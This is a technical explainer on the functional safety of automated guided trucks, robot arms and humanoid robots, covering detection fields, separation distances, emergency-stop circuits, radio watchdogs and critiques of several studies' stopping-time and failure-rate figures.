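Trucks often have fields closer to the shorter distance. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 required them to stop only for a stationary person in their path. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), defines the path as the area that the truck and its load sweep, so a worker standing beside that area is not yet in the path. The exclusions in the 2023 scope no longer include people who approach a truck or step sideways into its path. That change does not in itself lengthen any field. In this example, a truck that only has to stop for a stationary person needs 1.60 metres. ISO 13855 would give 4.48 metres, but a machine-specific standard takes precedence over a general one where they differ.

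If a person walks straight towards a truck with a 1.60-metre field and neither changes course, they collide about half a second after the scanner responds, with the truck still moving at 1.3 metres per second. Most people would stop or step aside, but someone carrying a box or looking at a phone might not. If a person steps out from a side aisle one metre ahead of the truck and stands still, the truck reaches them at 1.1 metres per second.

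Widening the field rarely works. The truck would need to detect someone approaching from the side when they are 2.88 metres away to stop before they could enter its path. In most aisles, a field that wide would include the racks and stop the truck permanently. A scanner also can't detect anyone behind a full rack. Site designers therefore slow trucks at crossings, put barriers at the ends of side aisles or keep people out.

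### Fields that change with speed and steering

A detection field long enough for full speed would stop a truck far too often when it slowly approaches a rack or conveyor. Engineers therefore store a set of fields for different speeds, and a safety controller selects one based on the measured wheel speed. Pilz notes that the 2023 truck standard has more detailed requirements for the active detection field, which is the one in use.

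When the truck slows, the controller must keep the long field active until the measured speed has fallen, not just until the planner has commanded a lower speed. The controller must switch to the longer field before the truck speeds up. Selecting the field is as important to safety as the scanner itself. If a fault selected the 0.48-metre field while the truck was still travelling at 1.6 metres per second, the truck would have only 16 centimetres left for braking and would hit a stationary person at 1.5 metres per second.

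Many trucks also have an outer warning field, which slows them without stopping them. ISO 3691-4 calls this kind of contactless sensor a virtual bumper, and its signal may stop the truck or change its speed or path. Suppose the truck in the example slows from 1.6 to 0.8 metres per second at half its full braking rate. It travels 2.24 metres, including the distance covered during the response time, and then needs another 0.48 metres to stop, so the warning field must reach at least 2.7 metres. This assumes that the protective field shrinks smoothly as the truck slows. With only a few stored fields, the long one stays active for longer, so the truck has to begin slowing earlier to avoid a protective stop.

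Field switching also allows a truck to pass someone. In an example from Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a person stands near one side of an aisle, and the truck's obstacle-avoidance software, which is not safety-rated, plans a path past them with half a metre of clearance. The truck may have to slow down and use smaller fields to get through. The software may plan this manoeuvre, but the safety layer must check the truck's speed before it reduces the field. Pilz tells engineers to verify both the field switching and the change of speed.

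When a truck turns, a straight field covers the wrong part of the floor. A truck turning with a 2-metre radius at 1.2 metres per second moves 23 centimetres sideways before it stops. Its fields therefore have to curve with the steering angle and cover the corners of the load, which can swing outside the track of the wheels. ISO 3691-4 defines truck speed as the speed of the fastest-moving point of the truck or load. If a truck turns on the spot at about 30 degrees per second, the tip of a fork 2 metres from the centre moves at about 1 metre per second. TÜV Rheinland noted that the standard's 2020 edition set no performance level for steering. If the field depends on the steering angle, the designer must still decide how reliably that angle has to be measured.

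### Arms that slow down as people approach

Robot arms can use the same calculation continuously. In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller limits the arm's speed so that it can always stop before contact. ISO 13855 calls this speed and separation control, and its definition also allows the machine to change its trajectory. The relevant speed is that of the part of the arm moving towards the person, which may be the elbow rather than the tool.

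The controller solves the separation formula for speed. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use this conventional rule as their point of comparison. With d as the current distance and C as the minimum distance to keep, the highest permissible speed is

v_max = √(K² + (a × t)² + 2a × (d − C)) − a × t − K

Their settings are a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a response time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a minimum distance of 25 centimetres. The arm may approach a person 2 metres away at 1.4 metres per second and a person 1 metre away at 0.56 metres per second. At 49 centimetres it has to stop, because a person could walk 24 centimetres before the brakes act, which would leave only the minimum distance.

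This rule treats a worker who is standing still or walking away as if they were coming towards the arm at full walking speed. That is a safe assumption if the sensor only measures distance. A system that tracks people's movements could in principle allow the arm to work faster, if the tracking is reliable enough.

### Predicting the closest approach

Parma and colleagues tested such a system. It estimates a person's position, speed and acceleration and calculates how close the person and the arm would get if the arm began emergency braking now. It assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant until the arm has stopped. The software works out whether the distance would be smallest at the start, at the end of the response time, when the arm stops, or at a moment in between when the person and the arm have the same velocity. It then subtracts the 25-centimetre minimum from that distance.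 If the result falls towards zero, a constraint on the motors' commands, called a control barrier function, makes the arm slow down or move away.

Suppose, with the same settings, that an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.0 metre per second but slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared. The arm needs 0.35 seconds and 12.5 centimetres to stop. The conventional rule assumes that the person covers 56 centimetres in that time, so it requires a distance of 94 centimetres, including the 25-centimetre minimum. The prediction allows 20 centimetres for the person and requires only 57 in total. But if the person stops slowing down just after the measurement, they will cover up to 35 centimetres, and the extra 15 will come out of the minimum. The software updates its prediction 500 times a second, which limits the error but doesn't shorten the time the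 arm needs to stop.

The test set-up used a UR10e arm hanging from the ceiling, a stereo camera that located 18 points on the person's body and a radar sensor that checked the person's position. Parma and colleagues compared three controllers in simulations of 15,000 seconds each, with the same recorded human movements and pick-and-place task. The conventional controller followed its path exactly and slowed down or stopped according to the rule above. The second controller used the prediction and could swerve freely. The third also used the prediction, but it limited how far the arm could leave its path and could also slow the arm down along it.

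| Controller | Laps completed | Points on the path reached | Average pace compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional rule | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Prediction, free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable |
| Prediction, limited swerving | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

A lap took about six minutes with the conventional controller and 19 seconds with the controller that allowed limited swerving. This suggests that the new method avoids many stops, but Parma and colleagues did not count stops or determine which ones were needless. The conventional controller could neither predict nor leave its path, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two abilities. Testing a controller that predicted but kept to its path would have shown how much prediction contributes by itself. The lap counts are also hard to reconcile with the average pace. If the controller with limited swerving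 completed 789 laps at 81 per cent, the conventional controller, at 15 per cent, should have completed about 146, not 41. Parma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In trials, the real arm followed its path with an average error of 1.1 centimetres with limited swerving and 2.3 centimetres with free swerving. At times the arm was still moving towards the person although the predicted separation had fallen below the minimum, because the person's movement had changed too quickly for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for such errors, which would lose some of the productivity gain. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the estimates of human movement are right and the arm can accelerate as hard as the constraint requires.

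In 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour, the software also failed to find a solution in the 2 milliseconds available and repeated its previous command. A single repeated command is unlikely to hurt anyone, but engineers count the failures of a safety function per million hours, and research software running in Python on a desktop computer is far from that standard. On a working site, a controller like this could reduce stops if a separate safety layer enforced the conventional distance, but that layer would bring back many of the stops that the prediction avoids. To gain the full benefit, the manufacturer would have to prove that the tracking and prediction are reliable enough to perform the safety function on their own.

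### When contact is allowed

Some robot arms are allowed to touch people, as long as the contact can't be hard enough to injure them. This approach, called power and force limiting, usually needs no fence, and its rules are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025. IBF Solutions, a machine compliance firm, distinguishes transient contact, where the arm pushes a body part that can move away, from quasi-static contact, where it traps a body part, such as a hand against a table.

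A simple model treats the body as a spring that the robot compresses. The peak force is

F = v × √(μ × k)

where v is the speed at impact, k is the stiffness of the body part and μ combines the two moving masses (m₁ × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂)). Take as an illustration an arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass that hits a 40-kilogram torso with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. At 0.25 metres per second, the peak force is about 110 newtons, roughly the weight of an 11-kilogram object. At 1 metre per second it is about 450. Designers can reduce the force by lowering the speed, making the arm lighter or padding it. They also have to consider pressure, since a sharp tool or a thin metal part can cut at a force that a rounded surface would make harmless.

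The same model shows why a loaded truck cannot rely on this method at normal speeds. A 3-tonne truck that hits the same torso at 1 metre per second produces about 1,000 newtons if the person is free to move. If the person is trapped against a rack, the truck's whole mass counts and the calculated force rises to almost 9,000 newtons, though the body would be crushed long before the force reached that value. An arm can combine the two methods by keeping its distance at high speed and, when somebody comes near, slowing to a speed at which contact is harmless.

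### The cost of keeping a distance

Long separation distances take up floor space and cause more stops. If people cross an aisle briefly and at random points, a 4.48-metre field will stop a truck about 2.8 times as often as a 1.60-metre one. Pilz warns that tighter spaces, higher speeds and greater throughput all make safety harder to achieve, and asks project teams to decide early how to balance them against it. A site can let trucks run at full speed and stop for every obstacle, or designate areas where they travel slowly past people with less clearance.

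People also adapt to the fields, in very different ways. In DGUV's studies, cautious workers kept an extra distance from the field, but others took the shortest route and accepted a stop if they lost little production. When stops do slow production, somebody may bypass the sensor or shrink the field. DGUV therefore recommends fields that follow the shape of the hazard closely and have no corners jutting into walkways. Warning zones also reduced the number of intrusions in its test.

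A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last part of its stopping distance, so shrinking a field even slightly can be dangerous. If someone shortens the 1.60-metre field in the example by a quarter, to 1.20 metres, the truck will hit a stationary person at 0.9 metres per second, more than half its original speed. The scanner will still respond to a test object and the truck will still brake, so a quick functional check may not reveal the change. The technician has to run the truck at full speed with its heaviest load and confirm that it stops short of the object.

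Engineers can instead shorten the distance safely by improving the machine. In the example with an approaching person, cutting the response time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds shortens the distance by 32 centimetres. Doubling the braking rate shortens it by 1.92 metres, but a hard stop can throw a pallet off the forks, and an oily or dusty floor may not provide enough grip. Driving at 0.8 metres per second shortens it by 2.40 metres without new equipment, but doubles the travel time.

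## Emergency stops and protective stops

A separation distance protects people only if the stop signal reaches the brakes. A truck may stop hundreds of times a day, usually for ordinary reasons such as reaching its destination. Engineers distinguish several kinds of stop, each with its own rules for what triggers it, what happens to the power and who may restart the truck.

### Kinds of stop

A normal stop ends the machine's work. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the stop control must take priority over the start controls, and the machine must cut the energy to its motors once they have stopped. An operational stop leaves the energy on, for example while a truck waits for another to pass. A powered motor could start turning again, so the control system must monitor the standstill throughout. ISO added the term "operational stop" to its truck standard, ISO 3691-4, in 2023.

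A protective stop is automatic, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button or pulling a cord. European machinery law has no separate heading for protective stops. A Slovak Office of Standards, Metrology and Testing table matching the law to the clauses of ISO 3691-4 lists the clause on detecting people under the normal stop. The difference matters on site because a truck may often resume work by itself after a protective stop but never after an emergency stop.

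### Stop categories on a loaded truck

A category 0 stop cuts power to the robot immediately, a category 1 stop brakes the robot under power and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop brakes the robot and keeps the power on. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows categories 0 and 1, with the choice between them based on the risk assessment.

Suppose the truck from the earlier calculations, which travels at 1.6 metres per second, has a pallet on its forks. In a category 0 stop, the motor loses power and only the mechanical brake slows the truck. Springs close this brake when an electromagnet stops holding it open, so it works without electricity, but a simple design applies the same force whatever the load. A strong brake might slow the truck at 4 metres per second squared. If friction can hold the pallet in place only up to 2 metres per second squared, the pallet slides 32 centimetres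 towards the tips of the forks and may fall off. A weak brake, intended mainly for parking, might slow the truck at only 0.5 metres per second squared. The truck would then need 2.56 metres to stop, twice as far as when the motor brakes it at 1.0 metre per second squared.

In a category 1 stop, the drive slows the truck at a rate that suits the load. The truck stops after 1.6 seconds, then the mechanical brake closes and the power goes off. The drive has to keep working until then, so the safety controller has to monitor it. *Safety application examples*, a manual for programmers, describes a category 1 stop in which the controller checks that the drive has stopped within a set time. If that time is two seconds and the drive does not brake at all, the truck travels 3.2 metres before the mechanical brake closes. A controller that continuously compares the truck's speed with the expected speed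 could react within perhaps a tenth of a second, in which the truck travels 16 centimetres.

Category 2 suits operational stops, such as waiting at a crossing, after which the truck should be able to move off quickly. If the monitoring detects any movement, the safety controller cuts the power and applies the brake.

The forks need a separate safeguard because a raised pallet can fall even when the truck is stopped. The EU regulation requires that loads not creep dangerously or fall freely when the power fails, so the valves in the lifting hydraulics have to hold the forks up without electricity.

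### From the button to the brake

Siemens publishes a worked example of an emergency stop circuit for machines that are safe without power. The circuit has three parts: detection, evaluation and reaction. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who all work for Siemens, compare it with the stop system they built for a walking robot.

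Detection begins at the red button. Pressing it opens two electrical contacts, each in a separate circuit, or channel. Current normally flows through both channels, so a broken wire has the same effect as pressing the button. In the evaluation part, an input module reads the two channels and passes the result to a safety controller, which checks its own calculations and switches off the output. The reaction part is two contactors (heavy, electrically operated switches) connected one after the other in the motor's power supply, so either can cut off the motor alone. On a truck, the loss of power would also release the springs of the mechanical brake.

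Many trucks have a safe drive instead of contactors. The drive's transistors must switch in the right sequence to turn the motor, so blocking their signals removes the motor's driving force even with the battery connected. Leuze's *E-Stop* distinguishes an emergency stop, which stops dangerous movement, from emergency switching-off, which cuts the energy supply. Parts of a truck may therefore still be live after an emergency stop, so an electrician has to isolate them before touching the wiring.

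Two channels are much less useful if one can fail without anyone noticing. If a contact in the button sticks, the next press opens one circuit but not the other. The input module compares the two circuits, and the controller prevents a restart until someone has repaired the fault. A heavy current can also weld a contactor's contacts together. An auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main ones, shows the controller whether they have opened. DigiKey describes a Siemens safety controller demonstration that includes a check for welded contacts.

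Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect. In the Siemens example, it is at least 99 per cent for the button and for the contactors. This figure assumes that the tests take place, but a stuck contact in a button is detected only when somebody presses the button. If nobody has pressed it for five years, one or both channels may have failed. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to make safety functions testable by the user, and staff at the site then have to press the buttons regularly.

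Some faults, such as water in the button's housing, disable both channels at once. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours and a daily test finds any single failure. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail between tests at a rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 24). If 10 per cent of failures affect both channels, a share Ding and colleagues call conservative, the rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly 4,000 times higher. The second channel then reduces the rate of dangerous failures to a tenth of a single channel's, so designers gain more from keeping the two channels physically apart than from adding a third.

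### Adding up the failure rates

Ding and colleagues give these failure rates for the three parts of the Siemens circuit, which add up to the rate for the whole.

| Part of the circuit | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (button) | 0.906 × 10⁻⁹ | 12% |
| Evaluation (input module, controller, output module) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction (two contactors) | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
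| Total | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% |

The evaluation figure consists of 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ each for the controller and the output module. The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. This rate is slightly better than the range for performance level e, the highest grade. Two hundred trucks with the same failure rate, each running 6,000 hours a year, would together have one such failure about every 113 years.

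Ding and colleagues also give a total of 12.4 × 10⁻⁹ under IEC 62061, another standard for safety-related control systems. This total is higher because the rate for the contactors is five times as high, although the rate for the button is lower. The hardware is the same, so the difference comes from the methods and their assumptions. The total is too rough an estimate to justify choosing one circuit over another because one comes to 7 × 10⁻⁹ and the other to 12 × 10⁻⁹.

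The sum also includes only the parts up to the contactors, so a truck designer has to add the failure rate of the mechanical brake. Failure rates don't account for an oily floor or for design errors, such as a button connected to the wrong conveyor. Phoenix Contact's *Additional application examples* warns programmers that using a ready-made software block for emergency stops is not enough to achieve a safety rating. They must do a risk analysis before using the block and take further measures in the rest of the circuit.

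An emergency stop button must also be within reach. If the rear of a truck pins a worker against a rack, the worker may not be able to reach a button on the front panel. According to an extract from ISO 3691-4 in a guide by TÜV Rheinland (2021), whether a stop device must be reachable within 600 millimetres depends on the clearance around the truck, the kind of zone and whether personnel detection is active. The standard's 2023 edition also specifies maximum distances between emergency stop devices, according to Pilz. Manufacturers sometimes put a collar around a button to prevent accidental presses, but European Commission guidance requires that the collar not impair access.

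### Reset and restart

An emergency stop button latches, meaning it stays pressed until someone releases it by hand. Under ISO 13850, start commands must have no effect on the stopped machinery until then, and releasing the button must not itself start anything. To restart a SAFELOG automated guided vehicle (2024), a worker pulls or turns the red button to unlock it, acknowledges the stop, and then presses again to return the vehicle to driving mode. Separating these steps gives the worker time to check that nobody is under the forks or behind the vehicle.

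A latched emergency stop is not a substitute for a lockout, because a colleague who finds a truck standing still with its button pressed may release it without knowing that someone is working on the other side. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. For maintenance, the EU regulation requires a means of isolating the machine from all its energy sources, which must be lockable if reconnection could endanger anyone.

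Someone could still be inside a fenced cell when a person at its edge presses reset. The reset must be a deliberate action and must not start any movement by itself. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 covers where to put reset controls relative to people inside the guarded space. If someone could reach the reset button from inside the cell, they could restart the machine while in danger.

Trucks would hardly be usable if every protective stop needed a manual reset. If 50 trucks each made ten protective stops per shift, staff would have to walk out among moving trucks 500 times per shift. The EU regulation therefore allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without intervention if this doesn't create a hazard. In its truck standard, ISO (2023) defines automatic restart as resuming operation "without outside input" after the conditions that caused the stop have cleared. Clearance, personnel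 detection and the kind of zone determine whether a truck may do this at a given place, as they do for the 600-millimetre rule.

Other machines have stricter rules. When a scanner stops a transfer car, which carries goods between conveyors, the German workplace guidance in *Abschnitt 5.5* requires someone to find and remove the cause and then acknowledge the stop manually.

The safety of automatic restart depends on how well the sensor covers the area. In the bottling plant accident, the truck apparently resumed its task because its detection field was clear, although a man was under the forks. A delay and a warning sound before the truck moves give a person some time to get away, but someone who is kneeling or trapped may not be able to. Designers can instead require a manual reset for the most dangerous movements, such as lowering the forks after an interruption, and let the truck resume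 driving automatically in open aisles.

### Stops sent by radio

A cable can carry the stop signal in a fenced cell, but a button on a warehouse wall has to signal driverless trucks by radio. An ordinary wireless network can lose, delay, repeat or corrupt messages, so if the button sent only one "stop" message, a truck might never receive it. Engineers therefore have the safety controller keep sending messages that permit the robot to move, and the robot stops when valid messages stop arriving.

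Ding and colleagues use a protocol called PROFIsafe, which adds safety checks to messages on an ordinary network. The network needs no safety rating, because the devices at each end detect its errors. The sender numbers each message in sequence so the receiver can recognise old or missing ones. It also calculates a checksum from the contents, and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect corruption. A 32-bit checksum would miss only about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages. The receiver also runs a watchdog timer, which restarts with each valid message and triggers a stop if it runs out. Wired connections inside a robot can use similar methods. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) lists a comparable protocol among the humanoid Digit's new safety features, along with a category 1 stop and a safety controller for level d functions.

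The EU regulation also requires a form of watchdog that automatically stops remote-controlled mobile machines if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. On any machine, restoring a lost connection must not cause an unexpected start.

A longer watchdog time causes fewer false stops but delays the robot's reaction to a lost connection. If the controller sends a message every 40 milliseconds and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random, a watchdog time of 120 milliseconds stops the robot after three lost messages in a row, which happens about once in 11 hours. With 200 milliseconds, five in a row must be lost, which happens about once in 13 years. A fleet of 100 robots would therefore have nine false stops an hour with the shorter time and one every 46 days with the longer. But when a person and a truck approach each other at 1.6 metres per second each, the extra 80 milliseconds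 bring them 26 centimetres closer before the truck reacts. Real losses tend to come in bursts, for instance when a truck passes behind a steel rack, so a longer watchdog time prevents fewer false stops than calculated here.

Ding and colleagues tested a radio stop on a two-legged robot that carried small cubes in an area of 3 by 1.5 metres. Messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the team set the watchdog timeout to at most 192 milliseconds. They interrupted the connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its network cable or stopping the safety controller, with three trials of each method. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The trials show that the watchdog works, but there were too few to estimate its failure rate well. If it failed one time in five, 12 successes in a row would still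 happen about 7 per cent of the time.

The team's estimate of the longest response time, about 1.1 seconds, also seems slightly too short. It matches the sum of the separate delays only if the radio message takes its usual time. If the message takes the full 192 milliseconds, the sum is nearly 1.3 seconds, and a person walks almost 30 centimetres in the extra time. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often the system stops the robot needlessly. Their robot also stayed within range of one access point, whereas a warehouse truck has to switch between several, and each switch can interrupt the messages.

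The simplest way to limit these problems is to keep the scanner, safety controller and brake on the truck. A protective stop then works without a network, and the radio carries only stop signals from elsewhere, such as a wall button or a gate.

### Which robots a button stops

The span of control is the set of machinery that an emergency stop device stops. Under ISO 13850, it normally covers a whole machine, but it can also cover a section of a machine or a group of machines. Spans may overlap, and people must be able to identify each one at the device. This is fairly easy on a fixed production line, where a diagram can go beside the button. It is harder with trucks because they move, and a button on the wall may stop every truck in the building, only those in one aisle, or only those from one supplier.

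Someone who sees a truck pushing a colleague against a rack will probably press the nearest button. If that button is on a second truck parked alongside, pressing it may stop only the parked truck. ISO 13850 requires designers to ensure that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing, which favours having each button stop more than its own machine. For machines that work together, the EU regulation also requires emergency stops to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

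But a fleet-wide stop has its own risks. Trucks may stop across a fire exit or in an ambulance crew's path, and a truck that stops on someone's foot has to be moved. ISO 13850 states that stopping all linked machinery can create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, and it does not allow an emergency stop to impair the release of trapped people or the fire-fighting system. A sensible compromise on many sites would be a wall button that stops every truck within sight, with the edge of the area clearly marked. If trucks can enter and leave this area, the system must reliably determine which ones are inside.

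Fleet managers may also offer a "stop all" command on a screen. Unless the whole chain from the screen to the brakes meets the requirements for a safety function, this is an ordinary command that can arrive late or not at all. Staff may still mistake it for an emergency stop, especially if the on-screen button is red. For autonomous mobile machines, the EU regulation allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are allowed only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself.

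### Why the button is a supplement

Both ISO 13850 and the EU regulation treat the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards, not a replacement for them. The main reason is that someone has to notice the danger and react. The truck in the example needs 1.60 metres to stop after its scanner detects a stationary person. If a colleague with a hand near a button takes one second to notice the danger and press it, the distance doubles to 3.20 metres. If the colleague first has to walk three metres to the button, it grows to about 6.2 metres. The person in danger may be unable to press anything, and at night there may be no colleague. The EU regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time.

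People can recognise dangers that a robotic truck's sensors were not designed to detect, such as a colleague on a ladder in its path, a leaning rack or smoke from a battery. The emergency stop button lets them stop the truck when they see one. Designers therefore assess whether the other safeguards reduce the risk enough without the button, and then add the button for events they did not foresee.

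## Robots that fall when their power is cut

Once an emergency stop has halted a truck, springs hold its brake closed, so the truck stays still without electricity or software. A standing two-legged robot needs power to stay upright because its motors must constantly make small corrections. If someone presses the emergency stop button and a contactor cuts power to the motors, the robot falls and can injure a person standing next to it.

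An earlier version of Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit was about 1.75 metres tall and weighed 65 kilograms. If a robot of that height toppled like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (√(3 × g × height)), and it could strike anyone within 1.75 metres. If its knees went limp, they would probably fold, making the fall shorter and slower but its direction hard to predict. Four-legged robots also collapse without power, though from a lower height.

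Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes safe by losing power, and the standards for stop circuits assume that every machine is fail-passive. A walking robot's safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only while its sensors, balance software, motors and battery all work. A software fault minutes after a stop could still make the robot fall on someone who approached because it was standing still.

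A controlled sit or kneel partly solves this. The robot lowers itself under power until its body is stable, then switches its motors off. It relies on software during the descent but no longer needs it to stay safe once the motors are off. It also takes up more floor than a standing robot, and people may be close by.

The choice also affects the stop category. A robot that kneels and then cuts its power performs a category 1 stop. One that stands and balances keeps its power on, so it performs a category 2 stop, which ISO 13850 does not allow for emergency stops. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's balanced stand to category 1, but the comparison holds only if the power eventually goes off, and they leave open whether and when it does.

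### Stopping with one foot in the air

A two-legged robot is stable when its weight acts within the area that its feet cover and enclose. That area is long when both feet are on the floor, one in front of the other, and a walking robot can slow down by pushing against the floor with its front foot. The area shrinks to a single sole when the robot lifts one foot.

The capture point is the spot where a moving robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a stick, its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

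distance = v × √(h ÷ g)

where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot that walks at 0.8 metres per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the distance is 24 centimetres. If the toes of the standing foot reach only 15 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the robot cannot stop on that foot. It has to swing the other foot forward, put it down near the capture point and only then come to rest. At 0.4 metres per second the distance is 12 centimetres, so the robot could in principle stop without another step.

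A stop command therefore takes longer at some moments of the stride than at others, so engineers have to calculate the separation distance from the longest stopping time. They can't shorten that time just by braking harder, because stopping too abruptly can tip the robot further than its balance software can correct. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed to the range in which the robot can still recover, and using physical protection against falls.

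### The Siemens test cell

Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. The robot picks up a 2.5-centimetre cube at one workstation, walks along a conveyor and puts the cube down at another. The conveyor encloses most of the 3 by 1.5 metre area, and a light curtain guards the side open to operators. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop message by radio, and the robot comes to a balanced stand. It stays there until an operator clears the curtain or releases the button, then acknowledges the stop on a control panel. The robot also stops for obstacles that its laser scanner detects, but the team left this function out of the safety assessment because nobody has established how reliable or independent it is.

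Everything up to the outgoing radio message consists of certified industrial parts, so engineers can calculate their combined failure rate with established methods. In the Siemens reference circuit, the corresponding parts have a combined rate of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and two contactors complete the chain. In the humanoid, radio reception and balance software replace the contactors. No one knows their failure rate, so no one can calculate a rate for the whole chain. If, for illustration, the balance software failed to carry out a stop safely once in 10,000 hours of operation, its failure rate would be about 17,000 times the rate for the certified parts and slightly too high even for performance level a.

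A software controller on the robot's own computer receives the radio message and passes the stop command to the balance software. The controller is written in a standard industrial programming language, so engineers can inspect how it handles the message. But the computer is an ordinary commercial one without a safety rating, and it also runs the balance software. A single crash could therefore leave the robot unable to receive stop messages or stay standing.

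The team's timing budget gives the delay at each stage.

| Stage | Time (milliseconds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 | Data sheet |
| Input module reads the signal | 4 to 10 | Configured |
| Safety controller completes a cycle | 15 to 40 | Measured |
| Radio message arrives | 30 to 39, at most 192 | Measured, with watchdog limit |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5 to 20 | Measured |
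| Robot comes to a stand | 300 to 1,000 | Measured from video |

The longest times add up to 1.12 seconds if the radio message takes its usual time, as the team's estimate assumes, and 1.27 seconds if it takes as long as the watchdog allows. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the longer time increases the separation distance from 1.79 to 2.04 metres. A light curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres would add another 13 centimetres to allow for reach.

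If the curtain has to stand 2.04 metres from the nearest point the robot can reach, the 4.5-square-metre cell grows by 3.1 or 6.1 square metres, depending on which side is open. If the robot can also walk towards the opening, at 0.5 metres per second for example, it may cover up to 64 centimetres before it stops. A fixed arm that stops in 0.3 seconds needs only about half a metre of separation. Almost all of the difference comes from the robot's own stopping time, so a faster radio link would help little.

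In Ding and colleagues' 12 trials with lost communication, the robot took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to come to a standstill. They consider these times consistent with this budget, but the longest slightly exceeds it, since the watchdog limit and the longest measured stop add up to only 1.19 seconds. If a person broke the light curtain, the curtain, input module and controller could add as much as 61 milliseconds, for a total of 1.36 seconds and a distance of 2.18 metres. More trials might well produce a slower stop.

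The team planned 20 to 30 trials for each kind of disturbance, including someone breaking the curtain while the robot walks, picks up a cube or puts one down. So far it has reported outcomes only for lost communication. It has not published how far the robot travels before stopping at different speeds, or how many lost radio messages the system tolerates. The study does not break down stopping times by the robot's position in its stride, and it gives neither the robot's walking speed nor a final separation distance. The most important unknown is how the balance software behaves when a sensor, motor or computer fails during a stop.

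### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot could avoid some falls if its software detected that stopping was about to become unsafe. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to detect this. Three members of the Siemens team took part.

The monitor takes the robot's current state, including the positions and speeds of its joints. It estimates the probability that the robot, if it began to stop now, would reach a fixed final stance within a time limit without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit. The safe-stoppable envelope is the set of states for which this probability is above a chosen threshold. The robot should begin its stop before it leaves that envelope.

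Sun and colleagues could not collect enough examples on a real robot, because failed stops might destroy it and nobody can place a robot in an arbitrary mid-stride position. Instead, they recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it elsewhere and releasing it. A simulator restarted from individual moments in the recordings, ran the stop and logged whether it succeeded. Most moments were of little use for training because a stop would obviously have worked, so after each round the team took more samples from the parts of the task where the network had made the most errors.

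| Test data and training method | Training samples | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, targeted sampling | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real recordings, targeted sampling | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real recordings, even sampling | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

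Targeted sampling achieved nearly the same accuracy with about 40 per cent less data. On five new recordings of the real robot, however, the monitor missed about 6 per cent of the states where a stop would fail and raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of the states where a stop would succeed. The stops in this test were still simulated, so the results do not show whether the real robot would have stayed upright.

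The monitor's performance also depended on floor friction. When the team raised the friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states that the monitor detected fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. Feet that grip harder cannot slide a little during a sudden stop, so the robot is more likely to tip over. Laying rubber mats at a site could therefore make the monitor less reliable, even with no change to the robot.

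A more cautious threshold makes the monitor miss fewer unsafe states but raise more false alarms. At the most cautious setting tested in simulation, it recognised 99.4 per cent of unsafe states but only 62 per cent of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that more than 99 per cent satisfies safety integrity level 2, a grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. That claim doesn't hold for a monitor in constant use. Level 2 permits one failure in 100 for a function needed no more than about once a year, but a function in frequent or continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If a robot entered an unsafe state ten times an hour and the monitor missed 0.6 per cent of them, it would miss one about every 17 hours. Even allowing for misses that hurt nobody, that rate is far too high for level 2.

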